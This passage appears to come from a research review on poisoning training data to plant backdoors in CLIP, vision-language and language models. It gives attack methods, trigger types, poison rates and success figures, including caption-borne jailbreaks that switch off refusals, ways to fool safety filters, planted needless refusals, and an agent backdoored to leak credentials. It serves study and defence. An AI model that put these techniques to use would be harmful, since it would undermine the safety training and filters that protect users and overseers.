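Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains still includes the largest test of poisoned pretraining data. The test used a dataset of 408 million pairs, compared with 3 million in the 2021 experiments, and unlike in those experiments, the attacker could change only the images.

Losing control of the captions matters less than it might seem, because an attacker needs varied captions that mention the target, and a web dataset already contains them. For example, a thousand site owners writing alt-text about apples will describe them in many different ways.

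The study's ten target words were all names of ImageNet categories. For each word, Carlini and colleagues replaced the 1,000 original images in their copy of the dataset with one unrelated picture. They did the same with ten more pictures to attack a safety filter. Training CLIP at this scale is expensive, so they put all 20 attacks into a single ViT-B-32 model, which they trained on 16 graphics processors.

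In the labelling test, the model gave six of the ten pictures the label the team had chosen, which is the published 60%. With only ten pictures, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. All ten results also came from one training run, so they don't measure how much the rate would vary between models.

Each picture's 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The paper's appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too small. Across all 20 attacks, the model's training data included about 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the dataset. The attacks had different targets and probably did little to strengthen one another, but the team did not test any of them alone.

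The budget for each set of ten pictures was $1,000 (not the better-known $60), or at most $100 per picture if split evenly.

| Test | Training | Poisoned pairs | Share of the dataset | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one chosen image | From scratch on 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, patch on any image | From scratch on 3 million pairs | 300 | 0.01% | About 50% |
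| Carlini and colleagues, one chosen image, captions fixed | From scratch on 408 million pairs | 1,000 for each image | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 images |
| Liang and colleagues, designed trigger on any image | Fine-tuning a finished CLIP on 500,000 pairs | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.99% |

The two attacks on single images used similar shares of the data but very different numbers of poisoned pairs. Carlini and colleagues report only the setting with 1,000 copies, so fewer might have been enough. Nobody appears to have tried a patch backdoor at the scale of LAION-400M.

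### Making a safety filter raise a false alarm

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical system that used a contrastive model, and they hoped that early publication would keep developers from relying on one. The next year, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter built on CLIP.

Its developers did not document the filter. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operates. Once the generator has made a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding. The filter compares this with 17 fixed embeddings, each of which stands for a sensitive concept and has its own threshold. It blacks out the picture if

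similarity(picture, concept k) > threshold k

for at least one of the 17. Three further concepts lower all the thresholds when a picture comes close to them. The developers had published only the embeddings and not the words behind them. By trying out a long list of candidate words, Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts were sexual and that the other three described children.

Carlini and colleagues tried to make this filter block ten harmless pictures by using each one to replace the images in 1,000 pairs that LAION's metadata labelled "unsafe". Training then moved each picture's embedding toward those of the sensitive concepts. The filter flagged nine of the ten (95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%). This matches the 90% rate in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives "above 90%".

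In each of these successful attacks, the filter blocked something harmless. The experiment did not test whether anything harmful could get through.

The experiment also did not compromise the filter that Stable Diffusion's users had installed. That filter relied on OpenAI's CLIP, which OpenAI had trained earlier on its own data, so no change to LAION-400M could affect it. Carlini and colleagues trained a new CLIP, so they presumably had to recompute the 17 concept embeddings to match it. The result applies to a filter built on an encoder trained from a poisoned download.

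Carlini and colleagues don't report how often a clean model flags the same ten pictures. The filter makes such mistakes even without an attacker. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Even so, nine false alarms among ten harmless pictures would be surprising without the poison.

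False alarms can still do damage. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) treats them as a denial-of-service attack on the newer vision-language models that screen requests. If the screening model flags everything as unsafe, users get no answers. The attacker there alters the images sent to the model, not its training data. Poisoning one picture in advance could instead make a platform block a news photo or a campaign poster each time someone uploads it. It would do less against an image generator, which seldom produces the same picture twice.

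### Getting a harmful image past a filter

For a moderator, passing a harmful image as safe is a worse error than flagging a safe one. It is also harder to cause by poisoning in a filter like Stable Diffusion's, because a safe image is flagged if it exceeds any one of the 17 thresholds, while a harmful image must stay below all of them to pass. Training the model to match a harmful image with an innocent caption would tend to move the image away from the sensitive concepts, but perhaps not far enough from each one.

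A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker than poison that targets a single picture, because it could work on any image that carries the trigger. The patch that Carlini and Terzis planted should in principle pull a violent or sexual picture toward a harmless category, just as it pulls a picture of a dog. The results from Liang and colleagues suggest that this effect can also carry over to a classifier built on the encoder. But no one appears to have published a test that involved poisoning a CLIP model this way and counting the harmful images that got past a safety filter.

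An attacker may not need poisoned data to defeat a weak filter. Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's safety filter did nothing to stop violence or gore, and that one ordinary prompt for an explicit scene got past it about half the time. Poisoning would help an attacker more against a filter that otherwise works well.

The most direct evidence that poisoned data can let harmful images past a safety filter comes from hateful memes, which combine a picture with a short text. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training examples in three public collections. They assumed that the attacker could add memes and labels to a dataset but could not control how anyone trained a detector on it. Their trigger was a small mark that looks like part of the meme's text. Software that reads text from the image can also pick up the mark, so the trigger reaches both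 the image and the text side of the detector. They wanted the detector to label any hateful meme with the mark "not hateful".

They trained each of six kinds of detector three times on each collection and averaged the results. The ranges below cover the six detectors. The last column gives the approximate score of a detector that always answers "not hateful", based on the share of hateful memes in each collection.

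| Collection | Poisoned memes | Success when a person types in the text | Success when software reads the text | Accuracy on ordinary memes (software reads the text) | Always answering "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBHM (from Facebook) | 85 of 8,500 | 93–100% | 83–97% | 60–65% | 62% |
| MAMI (from Reddit) | 80 of 8,000 | 90–97% | 48–55% | 69–72% | 50% |
| HarMeme (from Twitter) | 30 of 3,013 | 83–99% | 56–67% | 80–87% | 74% |

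The software column is closer to how a platform would work, since nobody types in the text of every upload. The attack was weaker there because the software often failed to read the mark. Wang and colleagues still got around half or more of the marked memes past the detectors in all three collections, using 30 to 85 poisoned examples.

The detectors trained on the Facebook collection did little better than a program that never flags anything. A detector that already misses many hateful memes will also miss some that carry the trigger, so the highest success rates in the table are the least informative. The HarMeme results are more convincing because those detectors were clearly better than a program that never flags anything, yet a trigger planted in 30 memes still got more than half of the hateful memes past them.

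Most of the six detectors use designs from 2019 to 2021 and are much smaller than current screening models. Tests on text filters suggest that newer classifiers are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training data made a text safety classifier miss 87% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. No comparable test appears to exist for the vision-language models that now screen images, such as NVIDIA's or Ant Group's. These models learn from labelled examples, so a contributor who supplies both the image and its label, as Wang and colleagues assumed, could poison them more directly than someone who plants captions on the web.

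There is also no public report of a deployed image-moderation model trained on deliberately poisoned data, but people have trained moderation tools on images that nobody had vetted. Researchers train nudity detectors on the NudeNet dataset, which contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported in October 2025 that an analysis had found nearly 680 images in the dataset that the charity knew or suspected to show the abuse or exploitation of minors. The charity searched only for material it already knew, so there may be more.

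Nothing suggests that anyone put the images there to change how a detector behaves, but they give an idea of how long unwanted material can go unnoticed in this kind of data. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The images made up about 0.1% of the dataset, ten times the poison rate that gave Carlini and Terzis a working backdoor half the time.

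## Can poisoned captions switch off a chat model's refusals?

Poisoned captions can switch off refusals in small open models, but captions alone do it unreliably. Tao and colleagues replaced the captions of 92 images in a fine-tuning set with a jailbreak text, which gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. When the model was later shown one of those images, it gave harmful answers in 83.5% of tests with one jailbreak text and 28.1% with another. Attackers do better if they can supply complete examples, each with a harmful request and an answer that complies. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a comparison of 12 attacks, reports success rates close to 100% for several of them when about 1% of the training data is poisoned.

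### How a caption becomes a jailbreak

The attacker in Tao and colleagues' study uploads image-caption pairs to a shared dataset and has no other access to the model. The pictures are ordinary and unaltered. During fine-tuning, the developer's program shows the model each picture, prompts it for a detailed description, and trains it to produce the caption. In a poisoned pair, the caption is jailbreak text, so the model learns to give that text as the picture's description.

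The attack then takes two turns. The attacker shows the model the picture and asks for a description, and the model replies with the jailbreak text. Next, the attacker asks a harmful question. The model reads the whole conversation before it answers, so its earlier reply works as a jailbreak. The attacker never types the jailbreak text, so a filter that checks only the user's messages would miss it. A filter that also checks the model's replies could catch it after the first turn.

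The picture has little effect by itself. When the team put the picture and the harmful question into a single turn, the attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 20.3% with the first jailbreak text and from 28.1% to 0.4% with the second. Without any attack, the original model gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the questions.

This training doesn't teach the model to obey its own earlier replies, but an attacker who can poison whole conversations could. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes such a backdoor in text-only models, triggered by something the model wrote in an earlier answer. The backdoor often succeeded in nearly 100% of tests at a 5% poison rate.

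### Results for one to 92 poisoned images

Tao and colleagues mainly tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 9,198 images with descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. They took two popular jailbreak texts from a public website. One is an instruction for the model to play the opposite of its usual self, and the other is a request to answer as a fictional character.

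The team also had Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, judge the answers to check ChatGPT's judgements. The table shows both sets of results, with corrected poison rates because the paper's labels are 100 times too small.

| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Role-play text, ChatGPT as judge | Role-play text, Llama Guard as judge | Fiction text, ChatGPT as judge | Fiction text, Llama Guard as judge |
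|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1% | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None; attacker types the text into the original model | 0% | 48.6% | 39.6% | 69.2% | 68.5% |

A model fine-tuned on the same images with clean captions scored 8.8%. The paper's headline claim is that one poisoned image raises the success rate by 51.2 percentage points, which is the difference between 60.0% and this 8.8%. Compared with the original model's 21.6%, the rise is 38.4 points.

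The poisoned models behaved normally on other pictures. With 92 poisoned images and the role-play text, the model's captions matched the reference captions about as well as the clean model's did. The poisoned model scored 44.6 on a test of 1,000 questions about images, against 43.9 for the clean model.

The choice of text mattered more than the number of images. The fiction text was the stronger of the two when typed into the original model, but it almost never worked through fewer than 92 images. A test in which the team typed each text into the model poisoned with it helps explain why. The role-play text succeeded 81.2% of the time, up from 48.6% on the original model, while the fiction text succeeded 22.4% of the time, down from 69.2%. The picture had similar success rates in the same models (83.5% for role-play and 28.1% for fiction).

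The picture therefore seems to have been a good stand-in for the typed text, and fine-tuning had changed how well each text worked. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's training run cannot easily predict that change. An attacker who chose a jailbreak text by testing on the public version of the model, as Tao and colleagues did, would have picked the wrong text.

### How far to trust the one-image result

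The 60% rate of harmful answers for a single poisoned image is probably based on five answers. Llama Guard's rates for one, five and nine poisoned images correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 5, 25 and 45, as they would if there were five questions per poisoned image. If so, three of the five answers were harmful, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The result shows that one image can be enough, but five answers would be too few to estimate reliably how often it is.

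The two judges also give different trends. The role-play attack was strongest with 92 images according to ChatGPT's labels, but weakest with 92 and strongest with one according to Llama Guard's. ChatGPT's labels matched human judgement on 91% of a random sample, which is good overall but leaves room for large errors in a particular setting. ChatGPT also labelled 21.6% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 0.9% for Llama Guard. Both judges labelled far more answers as harmful after poisoning with the role-play text, so the attack clearly had an effect.

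The choice of questions makes all the rates look higher. Tao and colleagues kept a harmful question only if at least one of their comparison methods could get an unpoisoned model to answer it, so the test leaves out questions that the model always refused.

Other models were harder to attack with the role-play text, but not with the fiction text. With nine poisoned images, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 27.3% of the time with the role-play text and 22.2% with the fiction text, compared with 10.6% without an attack. Qwen-VL-Chat, an early Alibaba model with more safety training, gave harmful answers 23.1% of the time with the role-play text and 30.1% with the fiction text at a poison rate of 1%, compared with 11.3% for plain questions. For that model, the team had selected questions on which the typed jailbreak texts worked every time, so replacing the texts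 with a picture removed more than two thirds of their effect.

Tao and colleagues suspect that Qwen's chat format weakened the attack. The format marks each turn of a conversation as the user's or the model's, which may stop the model from treating its own reply as an instruction. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the two-turn attack should also be weaker on other models that mark turns clearly.

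The team also kept the training light by using LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The results may differ for a developer who updates every weight. The team reports that part of the effect survived further training on clean data, and that most poisoned pairs passed a common similarity filter when the real caption was kept alongside the jailbreak text.

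### Supplying the request and the answer too

An attacker who writes complete fine-tuning examples doesn't need the indirect two-turn method. *BackdoorVLM* trained models directly on harmful requests that contained a trigger, each paired with an answer that complied. It tested LLaVA-1.5 and a newer Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and mixed 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones, a poison rate of about 1%.

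The researchers compared five planted behaviours, including loss of refusals. In a targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests. In malicious injection, the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's text. Concept substitution makes the model call one thing by another's name, such as calling a car a banana. Perceptual hijack makes it describe a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa, instead of the one it received.

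The table shows attack success rates at the 1% poison rate for four of the triggers. Each cell gives LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen2.5-VL second. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Planted behaviour | Unusual word in the request | Small patch on the image | Faint picture blended over the image | One particular image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100% / 99.9% | 0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% | 99.9% / 94.9% |
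| Malicious injection | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 93.5% / 29.9% | – |
| Loss of refusals | 99.7% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 99.7% / 100% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | – |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% | 98.9% / 79.1% |

The last column shows a simplified version of Tao and colleagues' attack. It still uses one particular image as the trigger but pairs that image directly with a compliant answer. This raised the single-turn success rate to nearly 100%, even on Qwen2.5-VL. The weak single-turn results in the earlier study therefore reflect how little a model can learn from a caption, not a weakness of images as triggers.

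LLaVA-1.5 complied 32.3% of the time with the small patch and 26.1% of the time without it, a difference of only 6.2 percentage points. Raising the poison rate to about 5% made the patch work 99.7% of the time, so developers cannot assume that a trigger that fails at one poison rate will also fail at a slightly higher one.

The scoring method may overstate these results. The researchers gave every training answer that complied with a request the same opening words, and counted a test as a success if the reply began with them. Such a reply could still contain nothing dangerous. Tao and colleagues' judges at least assessed whether the whole answer was harmful.

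Before any fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 already complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in this test, while Qwen2.5-VL complied with only 7.5%. Because Qwen2.5-VL refused more often to begin with, its results are better evidence that poisoned data can undo safety training.

When no trigger was present, the backdoored models mostly refused more often than the originals. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of harmful requests before it was backdoored with a word trigger, and with none afterward. This happened because the researchers had also added refusals of the same harmful requests without the trigger to the training data, to teach the model to tell the two cases apart. A developer who ran an ordinary refusal test on such a model would conclude that fine-tuning had made it safer. An attacker who copied this method would have to contribute more examples than the 1% poison rate suggests, because that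 rate doesn't count the added refusals.

### When a word and a picture compete

Some of the attacks combined a word with a visual mark, but the models responded almost entirely to the word. After training on such pairs at a 1% poison rate, the models stopped refusing in at least 99.6% of tests when both were present, at least 98.9% with the word alone, and at most 3.6% with the mark alone.

This is probably because the word is easier to learn. It reaches the language model directly, while the mark must first pass through an image encoder that the researchers froze during training. Once the word predicts the compliant answer perfectly, learning the mark as well would not reduce the loss any further.

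Training can override this preference. The researchers added examples that paired only one part of the trigger with a normal answer. In the most effective attack on LLaVA-1.5, the word alone then worked 0.1% of the time, while the word and mark together still worked 99.3% of the time. In the simplest attack, the success rate with both parts fell to 24.0%. Tests that try suspicious words one at a time would miss a backdoor that needs both parts.

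### Unfamiliar pictures and everyday objects

Attackers rarely know what pictures users will show a model. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in which the poisoned pictures look different from the ones users supply. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in other styles, poisoned 5% of them, and tested the resulting model on ordinary photographs.

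A small patch then worked on only about 8% to 23% of the photographs, depending on the style and on which of two photo collections the team used. A faint picture blended over the whole image still worked on about 97% to 99%. The team concluded that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and do not depend on a particular picture's content. They used this finding to design a new attack that places its marks over the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer.

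The researchers also built a larger training set of 350,000 examples from several sources, to imitate the mixed data that developers use. When 0.2% of the examples were poisoned, or about 700, attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. The planted behaviour was answering "banana", which is unrelated to refusals. Getting a model to produce one fixed word may be easier than getting it to drop its refusals, so the 97% success rate can't be assumed to hold for refusals.

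A trigger can be something ordinary that is already in the picture, such as a dog or a surfboard. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to score how strongly each training image showed a chosen concept. They added a planted phrase only to the captions of images that scored above a cut-off. In LLaVA's captions for three collections of photographs, the phrase appeared in 95.8% to 100% of the cases where the attack was meant to produce it.

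This kind of trigger also gets around defences that slightly redraw incoming images to destroy hidden marks, because a dog in the image is still recognisable after redrawing. Users would set it off by accident, so it suits an attacker who wants a product to fail in public rather than one who wants private access to a jailbroken model.

On COCO, the largest collection, the attack lowered a standard caption-quality score from 137.8 to 118.0, a drop that a developer might notice. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the training process and can give the poisoned examples more weight than the clean ones. In one test on a smaller model, BLIP-2, raising the poison rate from 1% to 2% increased the success rate for the concept "uniform" from 16.7% to 60%. The researchers did not test whether a visible object could switch off refusals.

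In these attacks, the attacker must choose the planted behaviour before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed that limit for captions in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They pasted small pictures into the corner of larger ones and captioned each result with a description of only the small picture. The model learned to describe whatever was in the corner, including small pictures it had never seen in training.

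The attacker can therefore choose the false caption after the model is in use. Lin and colleagues also disguised the small picture as faint noise or a meaningless patch. The method worked on three open models, including Qwen3-VL. It makes a model describe images falsely, which could mislead a moderation system, but the team did not use it to remove refusals.

### Where in the model the backdoor sits

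If backdoors always formed in the same part of a vision-language model, a developer could inspect that part or leave it untrained. Tao and colleagues tested this by repeating their 92-image attack with most of the model frozen. When they trained only the connecting layer, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time with the role-play text and 8.8% with the fiction text, about the same as for unpoisoned models. When they trained four layers in the middle of the language model, the rates were 65.2% and 62.7%. They concluded that the backdoor is in the language model.

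*ProjLens* reports the opposite result for the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The researchers trained only the connecting layer and planted a backdoor, triggered by an oil-painting style, that removed refusals in 82% of tests.

| Part of the model trained | Tao and colleagues, 1% poison (role-play / fiction text) | *BackdoorVLM*, 5% poison, small patch | *ProjLens*, about 9% poison, painting style |
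|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | – | 97.1% | – |
| Connecting layer only | 22.3% / 8.8% | – | 82.0% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% / 14.3% | – | – |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% / 62.7% | – | – |
| Last four layers | 44.9% / 31.6% | – | – |
| Whole language model | – | 97.1% | – |
| Language model and connecting layer | 83.5% / 28.1% | 97.1% | – |
| Everything | – | 99.7% | – |

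The difference in poison rate may explain part of the disagreement, but the two attacks also require the model to learn different things. In Tao and colleagues' attack, the model must reproduce a long text word for word when shown one photograph. A connecting layer only translates image features, so it has little room to store such a text. The *ProjLens* attack needs only a single switch between refusing and complying, which a connecting layer can learn.

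The researchers worked out how the switch operates. They compared the connecting layer's output for the same image before and after the poisoned training. Nearly all of the change followed a simple pattern:

change in image token j ≈ sizeⱼ × v

Here v is a single direction shared by all tokens in both clean and triggered images, and sizeⱼ is how far token j moves along it. The size rises almost in proportion to the strength of the features that the image encoder passes on for that token, with a correlation above 0.95. According to the researchers, the trigger changes the strength of some features, which changes how far those tokens move toward the planted behaviour. Tokens from clean images also move in this direction, but not in a way that changes the answer.

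In a version that planted needless refusals, the direction v corresponded to pieces of text that often open a refusal, such as "I" and "m". In effect, the image tokens prompted the language model to begin its reply with a refusal.

Small triggers worked for some of the planted behaviours. A local colour patch made the model add the attacker's text to its answer 98.3% of the time, and an icon on the picture made it describe a different picture 97% of the time. The needless-refusal backdoor succeeded 91.8% of the time with noise across the whole image, but only 1.5% with a small patch and 7.7% with noise in one spot. With the jailbreak backdoor, the model's score fell from 80.2% to 62.5% on a test of how well it avoids describing objects that aren't there, so routine testing might have exposed the backdoor.

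The *ProjLens* result means that freezing the language model does not by itself protect a training stage like Qwen3-VL's first one, which changes only the connecting layer. But an outsider would find it very hard to supply 9% of that stage's 67 billion tokens, and nobody appears to have tested the attack at a much lower rate.

*BackdoorVLM* found high success rates whichever parts of the model were trained, including the image encoder alone. Together, the three studies suggest that a backdoor can form in almost any part that is trained, provided that part can represent the planted behaviour, so if one component is frozen, the backdoor can form in another.

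Images can also trigger a backdoor that an attacker planted in the language model using text. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with models that already had a backdoor triggered by a word. The language model receives image patches in the same format as words, so an image can produce an embedding close to that of the trigger word. The team altered images to produce such embeddings, and the images then set off the backdoor with no trigger in the text. This worked on open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. The attacker needs the model's weights and must know the trigger word, but does not have to poison any image data, so checking the images in a training set would not rule out a backdoor that responds to images.

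### Poisoned preference data and newer models

Much safety training uses preference data, in which each example has a better and a worse answer to the same request. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V as examples of such data for images. These datasets are used to train models to refuse harmful requests that involve a picture while still helping with safe ones. An attacker who could poison such data would be interfering directly with the training that produces refusals.

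Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, describe what they believe is the first attack on image preference data that leaves every request, answer and preference label correct. They targeted direct preference optimization, or DPO, a common training method. For each example, DPO computes a margin:

m = (rise in the log-probability of the better answer) − (rise in the log-probability of the worse answer)

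Both rises are measured relative to the model before this stage of training. The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. Training reduces the loss by increasing m, so the model comes to favour the better answer.

The attacker changes only the pixels of some images, by amounts too small for people to see, so that learning from a correct example also pushes the model toward a wrong answer about other pictures. Attack success reached 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. The attacker needs no trigger afterward, because the model gets a certain kind of unaltered picture wrong.

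Human reviewers would have trouble spotting the poisoned examples, since each one looks correct to them. Jian and Yang assume that the attacker has the weights the developer starts from, which is realistic for developers who build on open models. They also report that the attack can carry over from one model to another. In the main example, the model learns to identify photos of Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising real photos of Biden. The attack is designed to produce false answers about pictures, and there appears to be no published test in which poisoned image preference data removed a model's refusals.

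None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The newest model tested, Qwen3-VL from 2025, appears only in the work on false captions. The direct evidence on lost refusals comes from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, all open models with at most about 13 billion parameters.

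## Do more clean data or later safety training remove the poison?

Neither more clean data nor later safety training reliably removes the poison. In the largest test on text models, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. In a smaller test on images, 300 poisoned images worked as well among 3 million image-caption pairs as among 50,000, but nobody appears to have repeated this with a dataset the size of LAION-400M. Later training on clean data has almost erased some backdoors and left others as strong as before. Most of the evidence comes from models that handle only text.

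### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples?

Adding clean data would help if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the dataset, because they would need more poisoned pairs as it grew. If a fixed number is enough, extra clean data gives no protection, and a larger crawl only gives attackers more places to plant poisoned pairs.

Carlini and Terzis tested whether more clean data weakens the backdoor by shrinking their dataset, because training on a larger one would have cost too much. They kept 300 patched images in the training data and cut the rest to as few as 50,000 pairs, training eight models at each size. They measured the backdoor with a z-score, which tracks how strongly the patch makes the model treat unrelated images as similar. The score stayed about the same at every size, although the poison rate ranged from 0.01% to 0.6%.

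With 75 patched images, the score held steady for datasets of up to a million pairs, then fell at two and three million. At three million it was about 2.5, compared with about five for 300 images. Carlini and Terzis suggest that more clean data makes no difference once the number of patched images is above a threshold. Their results also suggest that this threshold rises with the size of the dataset, since 75 images were enough for a million pairs but not for two million.

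The results of their attack on single pictures suggest the same thing. At the same poison rate, the attack worked half as often with the dataset of 15 million pairs as with the one of 3 million, even though the larger dataset had five times as many poisoned pairs. The two datasets came from different sources, and part of the gap may be chance because each success rate is based on only 32 models.

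The table shows what 300 images would amount to in datasets of the size developers have used since.

| Pairs in the dataset | 300 images as a share | Images needed for a rate of 0.01% | Tested with 300 patched images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 5 | Yes |
| 3 million | 0.01% | 300 | Yes |
| 400 million | 0.000075% | 40,000 | No |
| 2 billion | 0.000015% | 200,000 | No |

Extrapolating the result from 3 million pairs to 400 million is a guess. The attack with 75 poisoned images weakened somewhere between one and two million pairs, as the poison rate fell from 0.0075% to about 0.004%. If the lower rate caused this, an attack with 300 images would start to fail somewhere between 4 million and 8 million pairs, far fewer than LAION-400M contains.

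Large training runs can also differ from published experiments in batch size and the number of passes through the data. Carlini and Terzis trained their models on each poisoned pair 30 times, and fewer passes would give the poison fewer chances to affect the model. OpenAI's CLIP used batches 32 times as large as theirs, which reduces the weight of any one pair in a training step.

Larger models are easier to backdoor. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and always worked with 30 million. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, so the models' greater vulnerability could offset some of the dilution of the poison.

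The poisoning test on LAION-400M used copies of single pictures without a patch, so it does not show whether 300 patched images would work at that scale.

### 250 documents in text models

Researchers have run larger-scale tests with text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document was a normal passage followed by a trigger and then random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

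The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. For the smallest model, trained on its standard amount of text, the share was 0.0035%, about 20 times as high.

In this experiment, the larger models were mostly trained on larger datasets. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn, which could have hidden a benefit from the extra clean text. The team partly separated the two effects by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

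Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor more relevant to safety. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

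The extra examples in that test were all harmless instructions. None contained the trigger or a harmful request, so nothing in them trained the model to unlearn the backdoor. Similarly, clean images that never contain a trigger patch don't train a model to ignore it. This may explain why clean data dilutes such attacks so little.

### When clean data does and does not help

The number of examples an attacker needs varies widely between planted behaviours. In *SilentCall*, also a text-only study, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an AI agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent send the user's login credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

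A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Around these numbers, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses were almost identical. Backdoors below the 90% standard could still be dangerous, for example if they made an agent leak credentials a quarter of the time.

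Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, although their clean data only varied fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment. More surprisingly, clean data helped to hide the backdoor. A developer would notice an agent that often ran the malicious command without the trigger, and this was less common with more clean data in the mix. When clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

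Clean data weakens a backdoor if the data contains the trigger. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues show this for models that handle images. They fine-tuned CLIP for a kind of image search in which the user supplies a picture and describes how the result should differ from it. The trigger was an ordinary word in the description, such as "flower" or "red", and the attack was meant to make the search return a picture of Hello Kitty.

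When the team relabelled every training example that contained the word, the attack worked almost every time. They changed 116 of 28,225 examples in a collection of everyday photographs and 1,532 of 18,000 in a collection of clothing images. In a third test, on questions about medical images, poisoning 10 of 4,919 examples made the model give the attacker's answer 99.6% of the time. That figure is less reliable because the model went through the medical examples 100 times and most of the test questions were reworded versions of about 20 originals.

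Few outsiders could relabel every example containing a given word. The next table shows what happened when some or all of the clean examples remained. An attack succeeded if the planted picture was among the top five results for the photographs, or the top 50 for the clothes.

| How the team made the poison | Photographs: poisoned / honest examples with the word | Success | Clothes: poisoned / honest examples with the word | Success |
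|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled all examples with the word | 116 / 0 | 99.5% | 1,532 / 0 | 100% |
| Relabelled some of them | 70 / 46 | 73.5% | 919 / 613 | 69.4% |
| Added altered copies of other examples | 70 / 116 | 56.6% | 919 / 1,532 | 32.9% |
| Added examples with descriptions by ChatGPT | 70 / 116 | 2.3% | 919 / 1,532 | 0.6% |

The second and third rows have the same number of poisoned examples, but the attack was weaker where more clean examples contained the word. The team also made the poison differently in those two rows, so the clean examples may not account for the whole drop. The last row has the same numbers as the row above, but its poison used machine-written descriptions and hardly worked at all, so the method matters a lot.

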